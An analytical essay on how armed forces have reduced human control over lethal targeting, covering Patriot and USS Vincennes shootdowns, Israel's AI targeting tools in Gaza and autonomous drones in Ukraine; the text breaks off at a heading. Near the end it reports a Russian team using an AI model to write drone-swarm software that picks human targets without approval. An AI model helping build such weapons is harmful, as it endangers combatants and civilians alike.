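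The Army changed its mind because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to manage each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the success rate below 9 per cent. The Army was still confident in the system after the war, and it then reduced the training and experience level of its crews.

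### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The year before, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS *Stark*, whose captain had held his fire, and the United States had since told commanders they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

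The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what followed. Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between first detection and missile impact. Early on, a sailor using a separate IFF device read a code that Iranian F-14s used and announced an F-14. The device may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, since Aegis recorded only the airliner's civilian code. Someone then labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large display. One officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

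Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. As it came closer, a sailor kept saying that it was descending and speeding up, and he was reportedly yelling by the end. Aegis showed it climbing the whole time. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the sailor's reports without checking the console in front of him. Rogers turned the firing key when the airliner was about 10 miles away. Two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor, killing all 290 people on board.

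About three minutes and forty seconds had passed since Rogers first learned of a possible threat, and he had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. They blamed stress, lack of time and Iran's decision to let an airliner fly towards a battle. A medical team suggested that the false reports came from "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the sailor was so sure an F-14 was attacking that his mind rejected data that did not fit.

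Nobody on the ship was punished. General George Crist, the regional commander, gave the air defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure, but the defence secretary withdrew it on the advice of Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe had at first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists these claims beside the investigators' findings. After seeing a mock-up of the control room, Crowe recommended redesigning the displays. The large screen in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so Rogers relied on others to tell him.

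The *Vincennes* case shows how little protection a formal human decision can give. The captain considered the target, delayed and fired in person, without the information that would probably have stopped him. The case is a poor example of automation bias, because the computer was right and the crew believed one another instead. The captain of USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate without Aegis, judged the same aircraft harmless, although his task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

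### Two friendly jets

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado jet. Its software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not on those Iraq was known to have. It also listed the crew's training, the rules for firing, the battery's isolation and the condition of the Tornado's IFF equipment as contributing factors. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

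Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. His order removed the one thing keeping the system from firing, and it launched. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

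An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. CNAS (2026) describes humans as "in the loop" for both shootdowns. That fits the Tornado better than the F-18, where the officer in effect gave an order to fire without realising it. The two shootdowns were among Patriot's 11 engagements in the war.

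The evidence for automation bias is stronger for Patriot than for the *Vincennes*. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and a review at the Army Research Laboratory described a "blind faith in technology". The Army had already seen Patriot's IFF perform badly in exercises. It also knew that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but it kept promising a technical fix instead of warning the crews.

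All this evidence comes from inquiries after the accidents. Nobody tested whether a more sceptical crew would have held fire on the Tornado, and with a minute to decide and no IFF reply, such a crew might well have fired too. Patriots also intercepted several real Iraqi missiles in the same war, so the crews had some reason to trust the system. The F-18 case mainly shows an officer confused about the system's mode, which better training might have prevented.

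Hawley argues more broadly that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom needs them and then taking over within seconds, a point that does not depend on either case. An Army general who asked for his help after the war described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### An unspoken norm

Bode and the political scientist Tom Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. In the most recent case, in January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner with a Russian-made Tor, killing 176 people. The operator had about ten seconds to decide and could not get through to his superiors. The Tor has an automatic mode, but Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating it manually.

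Bode and Watts argue that armed forces gave up human control in small steps, each of which made sense against faster threats. Operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it, which left them with less to do on an ordinary day but a more complicated system to understand in an emergency. After accidents, armed forces changed displays, training or firing rules and went on automating. More governments bought such systems, and hardly any asked openly whether a few seconds to veto a launch amounted to control. By the time the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, they conclude, many states had tacitly accepted that it did. This is an example of the process that Bode and Huelss described in general terms in 2018.

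The best evidence for the argument is an American law that since 1987 has forbidden ballistic missile defences to use lethal force except by "affirmative human decision", a phrase that nobody has defined. Hawley found that the law made little difference to how the Army built or used Patriot. Officials and developers were satisfied even if the requirement meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". In practice the law came to require less human control, although its wording stayed the same.

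The United States, by contrast, tightened human control over its Patriot units in 2003. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army also added checks to the chain of command and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Air Force's rule weakened missile defence, because ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission to fire. Iraq happened to fire no more of them, so the Air Force never had to choose between keeping its rule and stopping a missile.

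A government may also keep using a weapon without believing that its known faults are acceptable. Few governments outside the United States could have known how little a Patriot operator did, so their silence before the accidents of 2003 became public is weak evidence that they accepted it.

### Leaving existing weapons out of the talks

Governments had a good reason to keep air defence out of the talks on autonomous weapons, since few would join a treaty that might leave their ships and bases exposed to missiles. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research observed in 2017 that the discussion had not been about air defence systems and others long in use. Bode and Huelss's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) reports that some government experts at the talks doubted that "fully" autonomous weapons existed or ever would.

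The British government told Parliament in November 2014 that a human assessed every target in British operations. It made an exception for a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, which find their own targets, but said that a person still had to authorise them to fire. A 2012 US directive had already made a similar exception. It exempted autonomous weapons that defended manned ships and bases against sudden attack from the senior review it required for others, provided that people supervised them and that they did not select humans as targets.

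Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition seeking a ban, accepted the exemption. In 2020 it argued that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they worked within tight limits, attacked munitions and let a person override them. This was politically sensible, but it treated the chance to override as evidence of control after the Patriot inquiries had shown how little control that chance could give. A negotiator who accepts Phalanx because a person can override it will find it harder to object when a government offers the same assurance about another weapon. ARI complains that the debate has often treated autonomy in weapons as a future development.

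The sources show that the talks did not examine Patriot in detail, but they are less clear about what effect this had. Delegates also disagreed about definitions and about whether they needed a treaty at all, so the talks might have gone just as slowly either way.

### Would the same standard apply to people?

The case for automatic air defence depends on conditions that are absent when a weapon searches for soldiers. An incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond, it is an object, and it threatens a place that the defender knows. The British government and the American directive both presented their defensive systems as special cases. On the reasoning of the *Nicaragua* judgment, a government that claims an exception for Phalanx accepts a general expectation that people choose targets. But the distinction between objects and people protects people less than it seems to, as the deaths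 on the Airbus show.

Bode argues that the lower standard has already spread to loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target. Early models such as the Israeli Harpy attacked radars without further human action. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and reach targets 5 to 50 kilometres away, so the operator may not know at launch what the munition will hit. Many seem able to attack without human approval, even if their makers say that a person always approves the attack.

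The Kargu-2, a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, is a disputed case. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. STM replied that an operator fully controlled its missions, although it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. Bode takes loitering munitions as further evidence that states accept reduced control. But STM's denial suggests that the company still expected objections to attacks on people without an operator. The similarity between loitering munitions and air defences also does not prove that one led to the other, since any army that wants to act faster than its enemy has a reason to automate.

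The evidence for a link would be stronger if a government cited Phalanx or Patriot to defend a supervised weapon that attacks people, or if an army held such a weapon to the same standard of a trained operator with a few seconds to abort. It would also be stronger if negotiators dropped the condition that exempt systems attack only objects. If armies instead kept requiring a person to approve each human target, while letting missile defences fire automatically, the practice would not have spread beyond missile defence.

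In 2019, Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, used past practice to justify more automation, but only against missiles. He said that many American weapons had contained artificial intelligence 15 or 20 years earlier, and that at today's speeds there was "no other answer".

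## AI-selected targets in Gaza

When officers in Gaza approved targets in seconds, they were hurrying to meet a demand for more targets. An air defence crew has to decide that quickly because a missile is already on its way, but officers choosing which houses to bomb are rarely under that kind of pressure.

Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts an exchange from a cabinet meeting about two days later, as the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth reported it. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi said officers had not approved that many. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.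 By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

### How Gospel and Lavender work

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used it in Gaza in 2021. The IDF (2024) describes it as a tool that combines data from separate sources and suggests objects for an analyst to examine. According to press reports reviewed by Human Rights Watch (2024), its suggestions include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the IDF attacks to shock people into pressuring Hamas.

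Officers who used Lavender say it gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Human Rights Watch found a description of its probable method in a February 2023 lecture by the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. In this method, analysts supply records of known militants, and the program searches for people with similar records. Computer scientists call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the program learns from confirmed members of one group and many people whose status is unconfirmed. A book by the unit's commander mentions clues such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones.

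Officers choose a threshold score, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", tracks phones and alerts officers when a listed person enters a particular place, often the family home.

All three are decision-support systems, since none of them fires a weapon. People can exercise control when they choose the training data, set the threshold, check a name and approve a strike. The dispute is mostly about how officers checked the names.

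### What six officers said

The best-known account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024 after sharing the material with the Guardian. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used these systems themselves. Fortune (2024) reported the story without verifying their accounts.

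The officers made these claims:

- At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.
- About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.
- A senior officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each name, only to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. "I had zero added value as a human," he said.
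- The army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. For a few senior commanders it accepted more than 100, and one source put the figure at about 300 for the brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

The officers also said that the army preferred to bomb junior militants at home because they were easier to find there, and that it used cheaper unguided bombs to do so.

Their accounts are not fully consistent. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with others' statement that the army approved the lists about two weeks into the war. B. said that the limit on civilian deaths started at 15, fell to five after a week and then rose again. Officers in different operations rooms may have seen different things, but estimates of how many strikes relied on Lavender depend on the dates.

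Some of them defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in war nobody has time to investigate every junior militant, so the army had to accept the margin of error.

### What the Israeli military says

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of people whom the army could attack. *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)* notes that Israel has also compared Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet.

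The longer account that the IDF published that June, and updated in October 2026, describes several stages of approval. An intelligence analyst examines a suggestion and its sources, and decides whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a military target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. A third person, an operational commander, then decides whether to strike after hearing legal and other advice. The rules forbid analysts to rely on a suggestion from either program alone.

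The IDF also denies using fixed limits on civilian deaths. It says commanders weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm, and never do this for a category of targets. It says most of its munitions are precision-guided, that Hamas hides among civilians (Abraham's sources partly agreed), and that the programs make analysts less likely to err. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, it said that if anything its tools had "minimised collateral damage". The IDF does not state in either of its documents how long analysts spend on a name, how often the programs are wrong or how many suggestions analysts reject.

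The accounts conflict largely because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. The army may well have required a thorough check that officers under pressure for targets did not carry out, although the officers say their superiors approved the shortcut. The army's claim that no program predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because in the 2023 lecture the Unit 8200 officer described a tool that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". Human Rights Watch believes this tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology.

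### 37,000 names at 20 seconds each

If one name in ten on a list of 37,000 is wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so this is not the number killed. If the officers checked 300 names by hand, the true error rate could, through chance alone, be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which runs Gaza's police and civil defence. Police officers and rescue workers are generally civilians under the law of war, so some of the names counted as correct may not have been lawful targets.

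Because the program scores the whole population, even a low error rate can put thousands of civilians on the list. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 mistakes amount to fewer than two for every thousand. Lowering the threshold adds more mistakes, and B. said that officers did so on days when they ran out of targets.

B.'s check could catch a woman whom the program had listed by mistake. But he said that most errors arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and in those cases a man's voice would seem to confirm the target. Other errors involved police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name. If, for illustration, one wrong name in ten belonged to a woman, the check would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 wrong ones on a list of 36,630, reducing the error rate from 10 per cent to about 9.

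Careful checking was possible, but it would have greatly slowed the bombing. B. said he approved dozens of targets a day. Checking fifty names takes about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take a little over four hours, long enough to look at some of the evidence, though he may have had other duties. A hundred officers working eight hours every day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about six and a half weeks.

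Better checks on targets would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths that the rules allowed. One officer described a typical house as containing one militant and ten civilians. If the army bombed ten such houses and one of the ten names was wrong, it would kill 101 civilians, made up of 100 bystanders and the man listed by mistake. A perfect list would save the 11 people in the wrong house, but the other 90 would still die because the rules let the army bomb a junior militant at home with his family.

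### What later reporting added

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. This separate investigation supports the officers' account of the limits. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but insisted that they were lawful.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army had a tool that worked like "Where's Daddy?", but could not document when or where the army had used any of the programs. In May 2024 the group had also found data that the army had apparently put online by mistake. The data covered 620 blocks of Gaza and seemed to belong to a system for tracking evacuation and predicting civilian harm. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census.

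In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described a separate intelligence database of 47,653 named militants. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, when Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 dead. This suggests at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians, though the magazine's sources said the database probably missed some militants. The army did not dispute the figures at first, but three weeks later it told the Guardian they were wrong.

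Sources said that this database relied on documents captured from the armed groups, so researchers could test Lavender by counting how many of its names also appear in the database. But the reporters obtained only totals, without names. The 83 per cent also covers the whole war, including ground fighting and strikes that did not involve AI, so it does not measure the software's accuracy.

In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) introduce their documentary, which is named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It includes interviews with 24 intelligence and military insiders, according to Sight and Sound's *NAZA*. The film adds testimony but is not a fully independent check on the 2024 article, which Abraham also wrote. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) discuss their paper on Lavender, which concluded that using the system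 leads to systematic violations of the law of war. The IDF still calls the central claims false in its updated account. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but notes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

### Who objected, and to what

UN officials and bodies objected most directly to the AI. Two days after the Lavender article, Secretary-General António Guterres said the reports deeply troubled him and that algorithms should not make life-and-death decisions affecting whole families. On the same day, the UN Human Rights Council voted 28 to 6, with 13 abstentions, for a resolution that criticised the use of AI in military decisions that might contribute to international crimes. The criticism was one item in a long text that also called for an end to arms sales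 to Israel. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza (2026)* records that ten days later a group of independent UN experts deplored the "purported" use of AI to destroy homes in Gaza. They also objected to the reduced human care that officers reportedly took.

Governments with more influence over Israel objected mostly to the civilian deaths and the shortage of aid. The White House said in April 2024 that it was looking into the Lavender report. In May it held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because of the danger to civilians in Rafah. Abraham's sources said American pressure was one reason the army had stopped marking junior militants as targets in bulk.

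Britain suspended about 30 arms export licences in September 2024, citing Israel's restrictions on aid and its treatment of detainees. It reached no firm conclusion on Israel's bombing, partly because it did not know what the Israeli army had been aiming at or how much civilian harm the army had expected. Britain's silence on AI targeting is therefore weak evidence that it accepted the practice.

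The international courts also focused on matters other than AI targeting. In South Africa's genocide case, the International Court of Justice ordered Israel in 2024 to prevent genocidal acts, let in aid and limit its operations in Rafah, but gave no order about targeting software. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, the former defence minister, mainly over the use of starvation as a method of war. Its judges said the prosecution's material supported findings on only two deliberate attacks on civilians.

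The example of the ten houses shows why it made sense for most governments to concentrate on the deaths and the rules that allowed them. But because of that focus, governments that might one day want to use similar software largely did not challenge the 20-second check.

### Suppliers and imitators

Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data* reports that Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's central computing unit, told an audience in July 2024 that the army was using cloud storage and AI services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google had fired about 50 employees that April over sit-ins against its Israeli cloud contract, but it kept the contract.

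In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. That August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had stored vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and in September the company cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It cited its ban on mass surveillance of civilians, and its other contracts with the military continued. Lavender depends on surveillance data, so objections to mass surveillance could still restrict AI targeting, even without agreement on how much human control is enough.

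The practice has spread most clearly within the Israeli military. Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* quotes Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands a military software unit, on the wider use of AI during the 2026 campaigns in Iran and Lebanon. He praised how everyone from headquarters to the soldier in the field now worked with the same data. There is little evidence that other armies copied Lavender. The United States began its own targeting programme, Maven, in 2017, so its use of AI does not depend on Israel's example. The IDF presents its tools as ordinary, describing big data processing as a technique that armies use worldwide.

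### Did the army keep the norm or empty it?

On one reading, the army kept the norm of human control. A person approved each strike, and Israel has never claimed that a program may choose targets alone. By the reasoning of the *Nicaragua* judgment, its denials support the norm. The IDF also says that analysts must examine the basis of each suggestion and may not rely on the program alone. That is more precise than the American directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and critics can hold Israel to it.

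The opposing reading is that approval became a formality. Bode cites reports from Gaza as part of her evidence that states have come to accept a lower standard of human control. She recommends asking what the person is there to do, which might be to correct errors, slow the process down, or be someone whom others can hold responsible. By the officers' account, a 20-second approval did very little to correct errors or slow the process down. In his book on AI, Unit 8200's commander had described people as a "bottleneck", although he still left the final decision to them.

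Ben Daniel adds that the law of war assesses attacks one at a time, so an army can defend thousands of separate approvals while the overall death toll goes unexamined. This is a fair criticism of the law, but almost any proposed rule on human control would require a human to approve those strikes, and more careful approval would not necessarily reduce their number.

If the officers are right, the second reading fits the first months of the war better. The army's public position still matters because the army has not argued that 20 seconds is enough time to review a name. It has not published its records, which could show how often analysts rejected a name and how long they took.

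## Autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine

Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their aircraft just before it reaches the target, because the enemy jams the radio link. Both armies have responded by having a computer on the drone do more of the pilot's work. In two reported attacks that killed people, one in about 2024 and one in July 2026, the computer also chose the target. In Gaza, by contrast, a person approved each strike, however hastily.

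### Why jamming favours autonomy

The most common attack drone in this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from its camera. It needs one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. A jammer can disrupt one or both links with radio noise. The links are usually weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, low enough for buildings or hills to block the signal, and close to the jammer that protects the target.

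*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones relying on manual control and a steady link hit their targets about 10 to 20 per cent of the time, and drones that can navigate for themselves about 70 to 80 per cent. At 15 per cent, an army needs nearly seven drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent fewer than one and a half. The study is based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and Ukrainian forces count a strike anywhere within a "reasonable radius" as a hit. But even half that improvement in hit rate would cut the number of drones needed per hit by two-thirds.

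Ukraine has other reasons to automate. It has far fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to keep them out of direct combat. CSIS also found that soldiers could learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

Armies can keep human control of drones despite jamming, however. In 2024 Russia introduced drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, and Ukraine quickly copied them, the analyst Samuel Bendett told International Policy Digest. A jammer cannot affect a signal inside a cable, so the pilot sees the target until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Bendett says early forms of AI autonomy adapt poorly when conditions change fast. Developers still hope autonomy will prevail, and CEPA, another Washington think tank, quotes a forecast that AI-driven drones will make electronic warfare "helpless".

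### From steering to choosing

In the most widespread form of automation, the pilot still picks the target. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes current Ukrainian FPV drones on which the pilot locks onto a target in the video and onboard software then tracks it and flies the last few hundred metres. According to CSIS, recognition software could at first pick out targets from 300 metres, and by early 2025 its range averaged a kilometre in combat and reached two in good conditions.

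A drone that steers itself to its target is not an autonomous weapon system under the usual definition if a person selected the target. The pilot can call off the attack only if the link still works and the drone is far enough from the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and two kilometres in 72. In 72 seconds, a targeted lorry can pull up beside a bus, or a soldier can raise his hands to surrender.

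A drone is fully autonomous when its operators give it only an area to search and a type of target to look for. Some models can operate with or without full autonomy. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026), an interview with an official of a Ukrainian drone-software company, mentions the Bumblebee, which is made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Ukraine's Khartiia unit has described using it. AI helps the Bumblebee distinguish a target and follow it to impact, with or without a pilot, even under jamming. Among Russian drones, *AI Arms Race*, from the government-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, lists the V2U, which uses computer vision to navigate and identify targets, and the Lancet-3, whose autonomous guidance has reportedly been unreliable.

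All of these drones need much the same equipment, a camera and a small computer. An army can therefore change a drone's software so that it chooses its own target instead of following its pilot's choice, and nobody watching it fly could tell the difference.

### Libya, 2020

For several years the usual example of an autonomous attack on people was the disputed use of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. UN experts reported that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability they called "fire, forget and find". But they did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in Libya or killed anybody. Wreckage can identify a drone's model but may not show whether it was in autonomous mode.

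### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) identifies him as the chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He described a single test about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to an area soldiers had set before launch, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", searching for targets and attacking them.

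Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports his account that the operators could see nothing during the attack. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The operators later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If he is right, the Bakhmut test is a clearer case than Libya, because someone in the industry says that soldiers deliberately used the autonomous mode and that it killed people. But he is the only source. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published two months after the interview, still called his statements the only evidence.

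SOFX reports that the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking at Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack, or the test may have happened earlier than the reports suggest.

The inspection afterwards found casualties, but without video from the drones nobody could know whether the men had been fighting, lying wounded or trying to surrender when they were attacked. The law of war protects the wounded and those who surrender, so the inspection could not settle whether the attack was lawful. Soldiers in this war do surrender to drones, and CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw no Ukrainian soldier until he gave himself up. Unlike a pilot watching the video, a drone that attacks everything it sees cannot recognise raised hands.

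CSIS's study, which drew on dozens of interviews, found in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". By Kokhanovskyy's account, the test had already happened. CSIS's definition of autonomy required a weapon to cope with complex and unpredictable surroundings, so one crude test might not have changed its finding. But it also seems possible that the study missed the test because the people who knew about it did not mention it.

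### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August the New York Times reported that nobody had been controlling the drone, and that it hit a wall on its way to the petrol station as Bubynets was running away (Kramer, 2026).

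Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the reconstruction, which is based on information from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station. As it approached, software trained to recognise certain objects was supposed to pick the exact point to hit. According to The Insider, those objects were propane tanks, and the drone exploded early because it failed to get around a building.

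Investigators had several reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved:

- The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Some drones failed to explode, and inside them investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars.
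- The drone's module was not encrypted, so experts could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing the types of target it could recognise.

The first two points show that nobody was flying the drone, but any missile on a preset course also flies without a pilot. The chip proves little by itself, since Ukraine's military intelligence has found the same module in a Russian cruise missile. The claim that the drone was looking for its own target depends on the code, and the public has only Ukrainian officials' description of it. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones but, according to Meduza, the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

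Ukraine wants the world to see Russian attacks on civilians, so it had a motive to make the case look as bad as possible. But its officials let journalists photograph the hardware, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it was a Jetson Orin, which the company said it does not sell in Russia. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July and said Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. I find the reconstruction credible, though an independent examination of the code would make it much stronger.

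It is harder to judge what difference autonomy made. The drone hit a building on its way to a petrol station in a city; its software did not mistake three civilians for propane tanks. The people who launched the drone had chosen the station, and unless it served the Ukrainian army in a way that made it a military objective, they had picked an unlawful target before take-off. A pilot might have steered around the building, or seen people running and turned away, but a pilot who intended to blow up the station might equally have killed more of them.

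Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that such deaths fall outside laws written for human decisions, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is a serious problem when a drone attacking lawful targets unforeseeably kills a bystander. It is less serious in Zaporizhzhia, where a prosecutor could charge whoever ordered an attack on a civilian petrol station without proving that anyone intended these particular deaths.

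### Freelancers with a chatbot

Groups outside the military are also building such weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a small team in Russia that used the company's model, Claude, to write software for a swarm of FPV drones. The team began the project, which it called "DronDoc" or "Serafim", in mid-May 2026 and used rented servers abroad to hide its location.

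The design went further than the Zaporizhzhia drone. Each aircraft would carry a small language model to decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. The drones would share information, and the software could select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. The team trained its image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, with "enemy" and "friendly" as the classes. Anthropic mentions no class for civilians. The demonstrations repeatedly used a fixed point in the Donetsk region as the target.

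Anthropic thinks the team were freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a Russian state body. They claimed to have funding from the defence ministry, among others, which the company could not verify. They had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no combat flights and draws no link to the Molniya drones. It banned the accounts. Only Anthropic can see its users' conversations, so outsiders cannot fully check its report, although publishing it does little to help the company's reputation.

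AI models can write guidance software for autonomous weapons, but it is still some way from working reliably. In Anthropic's simulated tests, the best model's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 per cent of launches and a moving one on 47 per cent. None of the models could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle. The tests also gave the software its target in the first frame, which is easier than having to find it.

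### What the two governments say about control

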